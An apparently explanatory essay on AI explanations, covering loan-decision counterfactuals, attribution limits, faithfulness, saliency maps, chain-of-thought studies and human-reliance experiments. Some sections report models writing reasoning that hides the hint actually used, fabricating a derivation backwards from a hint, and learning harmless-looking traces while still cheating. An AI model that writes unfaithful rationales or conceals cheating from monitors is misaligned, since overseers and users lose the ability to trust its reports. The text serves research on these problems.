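Suppose the applicant earns £24,000 and owes £12,000, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. She would reach 0.6 if her debts were £7,000, or if her income were £36,000. If the MAD is £4,000 for debt and £8,000 for income, the distance is 5,000/4,000 = 1.25 for the debt change and 12,000/8,000 = 1.5 for the income change. Of these two, the search selects the debt change, and the bank can tell her, "If you had owed £7,000 instead of £12,000, we would have approved the loan." But if customers' debts varied less, with a MAD of £2,500,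 the debt change would have a distance of 2, and the bank would tell her about her income instead.

A badly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, and looked for changes to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, a jump of several grade points counted as no larger a change than the same number of exam points, and the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With a scaled distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts.

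### Why attribution does not say what to change

The applicant could not have worked this out from the Shapley values alone. Debt has the larger negative contribution, which makes paying it off look like the best plan, but whether that would work depends on things the values leave out. The table gives the approval probabilities at two invented banks, which both have equal numbers of customers in each of the nine combinations of income and debt and both approve at 0.6.

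| Income | Bank A: high debt | Bank A: medium debt | Bank A: low debt | Bank B: high debt | Bank B: medium debt | Bank B: low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The applicant has a low income and high debt. At both banks, the overall average is 0.5, the average for people with low incomes is 0.4, the average for people with high debts is 0.3, and her own figure is 0.1. Her Shapley values are therefore the same at both banks, −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt. But Bank A approves only people with high incomes, so it would still refuse her if she paid off all her debts, while Bank B approves only people with low debts, so it would still refuse her if only her income rose.

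*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses similar constructed examples to show that an input can contribute heavily to a score without affecting the decision, and that identical contributions can go with different counterfactuals.

Even the sign of a contribution can mislead users about which way to change an input. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across the population. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, which is the highest possible, so any change to x would lower it. Yet x has a Shapley value of +2, which might suggest raising it further.

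The problem extends beyond these hand-picked cases. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers SHAP and other methods whose contributions add up in the same way. It proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these contributions can't be relied on to predict better than random guessing whether raising an input will raise or lower the output. The theorem doesn't apply to simple linear models. The paper recommends the more direct approach of changing the input, running the model again, and repeating this many times.

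Explanation methods designed to guide action have a different limit. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both point every user towards a helpful change and give similar explanations to similar people. For example, a model might approve small loans and large loans but nothing in between. Two applicants near the middle of that gap could request almost the same amount, but the smallest change that would get them approved would be asking for less for one and asking for more for the other.

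Attributions can still be a good reason to investigate. A developer who sees a high attribution for a watermark on an X-ray can remove the watermark and check whether the model's diagnosis changes.

### Examples and written explanations

A system can also explain an output by showing similar cases. Lipton describes a method for neural networks that compares the values a case produces in the hidden layers, between input and output, with those of earlier cases, and retrieves the closest. This shows users which cases the model represents as similar. Doctors reason similarly when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

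Examples suit people who know the field, because they can quickly see whether a comparison makes sense. A bank clerk who finds that the model has grouped a self-employed plumber with students might well suspect a mistake. Three other people's refusals would be of little use to the applicant, even if the bank could lawfully show them to her, because she would have to guess which of the things those people have in common led to the refusals.

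An explanation written by a language model comes closest to the conversation that Miller described, because the user can ask any question, including follow-up questions. Lipton discusses an early version in which one model chose the moves in a game, and developers trained a second model to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations of their own strategies. This training rewarded sentences that sounded like a player's reasons, and Lipton noted that even plausible explanations might not describe the system's decisions faithfully.

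In current chatbots, one model often writes both the answer and the reason for it, so it matters where the content of the reason comes from. If a language model turns a calculated counterfactual into a letter, someone can check the letter against the calculation. But if the model writes "we refused you because of your debts" without a calculation to work from, there must be separate evidence for that claim, as there must be for a reasoning trace.

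### True explanations that may not help

A single decision may have several true counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found three for one credit refusal in their data. The system would have approved the loan if the amount had been average instead of above average, if the applicant's income had been average instead of below average, or if her credit scores had been average. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead assign each change a penalty and search first for the changes that move the score most per unit of penalty. This produces a shorter answer, but whoever sets the penalties also decides which explanation the applicant gets. A bank that didn't want to discuss its income rule could set them so that the explanation is always the size of the loan.

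Sometimes the cause is something the person cannot change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack and explains that it would not have warned him if he were female. They suggest excluding such changes from the search, so that it finds habits he could change. That works for advice, but it could hinder someone who wants to contest a decision. In the law-school experiment, the two Black students in the sample had below-average predictions, and their counterfactuals included being white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the predictions depended on race. A bank that excluded everything an applicant cannot change would also exclude this evidence, so advice and grounds for complaint probably need separate searches. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

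A listener may not be able to use an explanation even if it is correct. "Her income was below average" may satisfy a manager who wants to know why the system rejected a loan application, but the applicant learns little from it about how to get the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest comparing her with similar people whose applications succeeded.

Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes. One counterfactual for a woman was that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. A doctor might use that, but the woman can't simply choose her insulin level. The statement also describes only the model. A drug that moved her insulin to 154.3 would change the score, but it might not change her chance of getting diabetes.

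## Whether an explanation matches what the system did

If the bank's chatbot tells the applicant that the bank refused her because of her debts, she can't tell from that explanation whether her debts affected the decision at all.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the system's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. If a model based its decision on a person's postcode but a chatbot gave a different, convincing reason, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. A complete printout of the model's arithmetic would be faithful, but few people would find it convincing.

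Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that persuasion is an aim of whoever provides an explanation, not a quality of the explanation, and concludes that designing explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue.

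User ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful to what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect how the system works.

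An explanation can predict a system's outputs accurately and still be unfaithful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the available data. A second model, built to explain the first, could therefore copy its predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, which the first model never uses. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

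Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something and observing the effect. For example, they can delete the words that the explanation ranks as most important and check whether the output changes.

### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

Research on image classifiers gave early reason to doubt that explanations match what a system did. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains a trained network, it should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and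 compared their maps with those from normally trained networks.

The methods Gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods stayed the same no matter how many of the weights were random. Some other methods gave mixed results. On a photograph of a bird, their maps still showed its outline after much of the network was random, but the plus and minus signs that separate evidence for the label from evidence against it were scrambled.

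Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines without a trained model, and got pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. People probably found the failed maps convincing because they expect the evidence for a bird to follow the bird's outline.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model. The map may still leave out what matters. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked nearly the same for a photograph of a dog. They showed which part of the image the network was using, but not how it used that part.

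### Why usable explanations leave something out

A designer might simply insist on faithful explanations. For large learned models, the following argument suggests that this is hard to satisfy:

1. A usable explanation has to be short.
2. A faithful explanation has to reflect the system's computation.
3. The computation of a large learned model is not short.
4. So a usable explanation of such a model loses something.

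How short an explanation has to be depends on who reads it. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and Miller's review found that people usually explain an event by one or two causes. These limits apply to what someone takes in at one time, but an auditor can spend weeks on a long report, and a user can ask follow-up questions. A large model can also have short explanations for single cases. A decision tree might have thousands of branches, but one application might pass through only six conditions. The premise that an explanation must be short is most convincing for someone reading a refusal letter.

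Researchers disagree more about what faithfulness requires. Rudin takes a strict view and writes that "Explanations must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a looser standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They define an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output, even if it omits the rest. By this definition, "Your debts decided it" could be faithful without describing millions of multiplications.

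Counterfactuals avoid the second premise in another way. "If you had owed £7,000, we would have approved the loan" is short, and the bank can check it by running the model again with that figure. The statement can be exactly true without describing how the model reached its decision.

The third premise is clearly right about the number of operations, but a long computation can have a short description. A program that sorts a million names performs many millions of steps, yet "it puts the names in alphabetical order" describes the result well. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a neural network's computation can be summarised as briefly.

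Barez and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a language model's explanation matches what it did. Language models spread a computation over many components that work at the same time, and they may reach one answer by several routes. A model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar ones in its training data. A step-by-step account can describe only one of these routes. Barez and colleagues add that much of the evidence comes from smaller models.

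The argument shows that short explanations of large models usually lose information, but not that they are false or that the lost information matters to the person asking. An applicant doesn't need to know every multiplication the model performed, but if her postcode decided her case, she needs to know that.

### Models that people can read

Rudin's answer is to change the model. For decisions with high stakes, she argues, developers should use models that people can read directly, because the explanation is then the model itself. Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using three rules:

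- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest

In all other cases it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules in data by looking for the model f that minimises:

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

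The number λ is the smallest reduction in the error rate for which the program will add a rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin notes that people make typing errors when they enter those factors. If they get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

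The comparison is weaker evidence against complicated learned models than it may seem. According to Rudin, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. She says that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. But she also reports that standard machine-learning methods predict rearrest no better than readable models. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it revealed errors in the data.

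Rudin claims that people need not give up accuracy for readability when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. This fits the bank well, since a loan application is mostly a list of such features. The obstacles she describes are practical. Finding the best short model is computationally hard and requires people who know the subject, and a company can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

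A chatbot has no such list of features to work from, because its input is arbitrary text, and nobody has written a short set of rules that can summarise a contract. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt by Gao and others to make language models themselves easier to interpret by forcing most of a model's connections to zero during training. This made it easier to find the small circuits responsible for particular behaviour. But such a model would have to be much larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is currently impractical.

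A model described as readable can still have unfaithful explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. For example, experiments have cast doubt on treating attention (the weights with which a network combines the words of its input) as a built-in explanation, as many researchers once did.

### Hints that reasoning traces leave out

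Many researchers treat a language model's reasoning trace as an account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7 per cent built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

A 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, described by Barez and colleagues, showed that a model's written reasoning can mislead. Turpin's team rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across a set of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

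Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, then picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. According to Barez and colleagues, the trace contained an acknowledgement of the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

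Newer measurements are higher and vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 questions to 12 models with downloadable weights, using the same six categories of hint, with every hint pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

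Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. The model acknowledged the hint in only 35.5 per cent of the affected traces when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own choice from an earlier conversation, but in 79.4 per cent when the prompt presented it as stolen from the answer key.

For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure is 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly. The rate also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge. A different procedure, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. It therefore makes little sense to quote any of these percentages as the faithfulness of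 reasoning traces in general.

People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who also read the reasoning trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used a rougher count based on keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young also reports that in 11.8 per cent of cases neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint.

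### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. They argue that a trace has to compress the computation, so it may leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

Researchers applied other tests to traces from three small models, using only traces that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the model then changed its answer, the trace had contributed to the original answer. More than 20 per cent of the traces passed this test in many settings, and up to 60 per cent did in one. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer.

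Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each response many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The chance stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in technical data or given by black squares next to an option, extra attempts made little difference.

The objection shows that a trace without the hint isn't worthless. Tests of faithfulness also measure different things, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. But users normally see only one trace, so they don't benefit if another might have mentioned the hint. The hint also changed the answer in these experiments, so someone who asks why the system gave that answer needs to know about the hint, whether a trace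 that omits it is called unfaithful or incomplete.

### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Even if a trace mentions everything important, readers may misjudge which parts the model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with simple school mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 each solved 15 problems, and the researchers split the 30 traces into sentences. They then removed one earlier sentence at a time, keeping the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again.

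In their definition, a target sentence sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if:

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

Here q is the problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose its most likely next token, so chance could not cause the difference. Another language model rated how similar the two sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They left out the sentence directly before the target because the model would write it again.

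Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. For every question, they saw the problem, the trace up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences. They had to choose the marked sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed target began. Participants could earn a bonus for a high score.

Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. The best participant scored 48 per cent. Neither a technical background nor frequent use of AI was related to the score, and people who took longer on a question did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

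Participants scored much higher on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 per cent) than on those from Qwen-3 (20.9 per cent). The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that its traces led people towards particular wrong sentences.

In one question, for example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began to plan what it should find first. The earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints was an obvious but incorrect choice.

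The definition explains some of this. The figure of 60 metres also appears in the problem, so the model can still get it from there when the sentence repeating it is removed. The test therefore misses sentences that the model uses but can replace. Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty with such tests, and add that a trace with a missing sentence may be unlike anything the model would normally write, which can make the model behave unpredictably.

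The definition also counts any change in what comes next, even if it makes no difference to the result. In another problem, about the price of 16 glasses, the trace had already reached the total of $64, and the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the opening words "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went on to state the total instead of stopping to check its work. The experiment did not measure whether such removals changed the final answer.

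Levy and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental gap between how people interpret these texts and how models use them. Their results more firmly support the narrower claim that people are poor at predicting what a model will write next if one sentence is missing. A reader who picked the sentence about 60 metres may have been right about where the information came from. But the trace is unlikely to make it obvious why the model double-checked one answer and not another. Levy and colleagues limit their findings to easy problems, two models and single sentences.

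### Correct answers with invalid traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a correct answer is a good reason to trust the trace that precedes it, using artificial arithmetic problems for which a program can check every step.

A typical problem gives facts about the animals in a salt marsh and the organs in each animal, and the task is to work out how many organs the marsh contains. The program has access to the correct quantities for each step. It checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity asked for.

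The researchers trained small language models only on valid traces, for problems that needed up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Just over half of the 750 invalid traces would have looked fine to someone who checked only the form and the arithmetic. That person would have found the errors only by comparing the traces with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Such a step can still give the right answer. In the paper's example, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so adding the manatees instead of the glands gives the same number.

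In other experiments, the researchers scrambled the first 10 per cent of the sentences in every training trace, and the models learned to write scrambled openings too. None of these models' traces was valid, but they answered about as many problems correctly as models trained on intact traces, even on the longest problems. With 30 per cent scrambled, models solved 75 per cent of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 25 per cent for models trained without traces. Text can evidently help a model reach an answer even when a reader could not follow it as an argument.

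Puduppully and colleagues caution that the 31.6 per cent can't be carried over to commercial chatbots, because their models were tiny by current standards and learned only artificial problems. They did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. An invalid trace can be faithful if it accurately records a mistake the model made, such as using the wrong quantity, and a valid trace can be unfaithful if it had no influence on the answer. The study does show that traces can become less reliable on problems harder than those in training, even if all the training examples were valid and nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

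Traces that help models most may also be hard for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of trace. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models, but 100 participants rated them the hardest to follow. Participants preferred the short, correct traces produced by a program, though these improved accuracy less. They also rated how well each trace agreed with the given facts. Bhambri and colleagues called this faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, such ratings measure plausibility.

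### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the computation directly. Barez and colleagues report a study by Lindsey and others at Anthropic of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers identified internal features, which are patterns of activity they could link to a concept, and traced which ones influenced others and the output. Some features worked like a lookup table, for example for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others did part of the calculation. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

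The school method explains well why 36 + 59 = 95 but poorly describes how the model got the answer, and readers can't tell this from the text alone. The model gave this explanation when asked afterwards, so the example is evidence about self-descriptions more than about reasoning traces.

The same researchers also found a trace that did not match what the model did. When they gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, it wrote a derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. Analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had arrived at 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

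Another approach uses probes, small classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Park and others, who trained one probe to predict the correct answer to a question and another to predict the answer the model would choose. When the two predictions differ, the network contains information that its answer doesn't reflect. The paper itself examines whether a model's internal representation of a mathematical problem matches its internal representation of what it will say about that problem.

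These methods are far from ready for use in chat interfaces. According to Barez and colleagues, the detailed methods scale poorly to large models, while those that need less computation, such as probes, often find only correlations. Changing one part of the network to test its role can have unintended effects elsewhere, and even experts can find the results hard to interpret.

With better tools, users would still need short explanations, because a map of a thousand features would help the loan applicant no more than the list of weights. A more realistic use of these tools is to check a short explanation against the system's internals before anyone relies on it.

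### Faithful enough for a purpose

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that every explanation method will fail in some cases, because every explanation is an approximation. They therefore propose measuring a method's degree of faithfulness on particular tasks or kinds of input, and asking whether it is faithful enough to be useful there.

How closely an explanation must match what the system did depends on what the user wants to do with it. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. Although this explanation is unfaithful, it can serve as a justification, because a doctor can compare it with the patient's symptoms, which may help her confirm the diagnosis. But it won't help her predict how the model will handle an unusual patient, and it could hide the model's reliance on copying.

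If a model's trace contains a plan to cheat on a task, a person or program reading it can raise the alarm without knowing whether the rest of the trace is accurate. Barez and colleagues accept this use of traces. They also report the view that traces are more trustworthy on difficult tasks, because the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. But the absence of a plan to cheat is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. In experiments by Baker and others, models rewarded for harmless-looking traces learned to write them while continuing to cheat.

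Users have little information for judging whether a particular product's explanations match what it did. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports. A single score per model would not be enough, since in Young's tests the rate more than doubled from one kind of hint to another.

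## How explanations change users' decisions

An accurate explanation of why a model recommends refusing a loan won't necessarily help a bank clerk make a better decision, because the model's reason may be bad and the clerk may not notice. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and compare their decisions with and without an explanation.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

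Counting how often people agree with a system is a poor measure of reliance, because a clerk who agrees may have reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure for experiments in which people decide first, then see the advice, and can then change their minds. It counts only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, use its two rates:

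- reliance on the AI = switches to correct advice ÷ cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right
- self-reliance = correct first decisions kept ÷ cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second. Someone who always relies on it appropriately would score 1 on both.

Suppose the clerk reviews 100 applications. Her first decision is right in 60 cases and the model is right in 70. They agree in 50 cases and are both right in 40 of them. In the other 50, the model is right in 30 and she is right in 20. The table uses invented numbers to show what an explanation might do.

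| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (30 cases) | 15 (50%) | 21 (70%) |
| Keeps a correct decision against wrong advice (20 cases) | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| Right because both were right from the start | 40 | 40 |
| Right decisions in total (100 cases) | 69 | 69 |

The explanation makes both correct and incorrect advice more convincing. The clerk corrects six more of her mistakes but makes six new ones, so her accuracy stays the same. A researcher who looked only at the first row would call the explanation a success. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues) calls the helpful switches "positive consultations" and the harmful ones "negative consultations". An explanation improves accuracy only if it increases the number of positive consultations minus the number of negative ones.

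Chatbot users seldom write down their own answer first, as this method requires, and doing so may change how they treat the advice. Some experiments therefore skip this step and compare how often people accept the system's right and wrong answers.

### Early experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations improve people's decisions when they have help from an AI that is about as accurate as they are. Across three kinds of task, the AI's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

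Explanations may fail to prevent overreliance on AI advice partly because people don't think hard about them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that push people to think, for example by making them wait for the advice or make their own decision before seeing it. These "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation beside the advice. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

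Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treated the same behaviour as a choice about effort. People may skip checking advice if it takes nearly as much effort as doing the task themselves. In their experiments, people looked for a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI. Explanations could reduce overreliance, especially on hard mazes, where following an explanation took much less work than solving the maze. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the lesson that an explanation must make advice easier to verify to be effective.

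*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to examine whether people and AI systems do better together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The clerk in the example is in the second situation, since she would have got 70 cases right by always following the model.

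A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others found that explanations often add nothing to people's decisions beyond what the AI's prediction provides. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites this result but notes that the effect may depend on the task. In one mushroom-picking experiment, for example, explanations did improve people's decisions.

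### Interactive and persuasive explanations

Most early experiments used fixed explanations, such as a chart of important features. If these fail because they don't answer the user's own question, a system that lets users ask questions should do better. In a test of this idea by He and colleagues, 306 people each judged ten loan applications before and after seeing advice that was right 70 per cent of the time.

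One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values, counterfactuals and predictions for an altered application. The first of these four used a dashboard, and the second used a scripted chat. The third used a scripted chat that also compared the model's reasons with the three features the participant had called most important. The fourth could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4. The table gives average rates for each group.

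| Interface | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct decision against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% |

In a study by He and colleagues, all four explanation interfaces significantly reduced people's resistance to wrong advice, and the language-model chat reduced it significantly more than the dashboard did. Only the plain scripted chat significantly increased switches to correct advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and no group matched the AI's 70 per cent. The comparison with people's own criteria, which the researchers likened to cognitive forcing, brought no significant benefit over the plain scripted chat.

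Participants also took longer with explanations, averaging 62 minutes with the language-model chat compared with 22 minutes with the advice alone. The percentages for resisting wrong advice are less precise than they look, because each person could encounter only about three wrong recommendations.

Chatbot text is more fluent than dashboard text, so persuasive writing might be what leads people to accept an AI's predictions. Marusich and colleagues tested this in a study from May 2026. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three-quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

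The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Even neutral, plainly worded explanations significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, but reliance seemed to taper off with the extreme style, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing.

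Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Explanations appeared to increase acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which would explain why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it agrees with what He and colleagues found on a different task.

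Matschak and colleagues suggest how one explanation can both help and harm users' decisions. They had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation based on the features of each case. People who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But they also tended to think the system more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both perceptions were associated with more harmful switches. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not people's perceptions of transparency, so the links from perceived transparency onward are correlations.

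### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people.

Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta gave the right answer to half of them. Its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table shows people's accuracy averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

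| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

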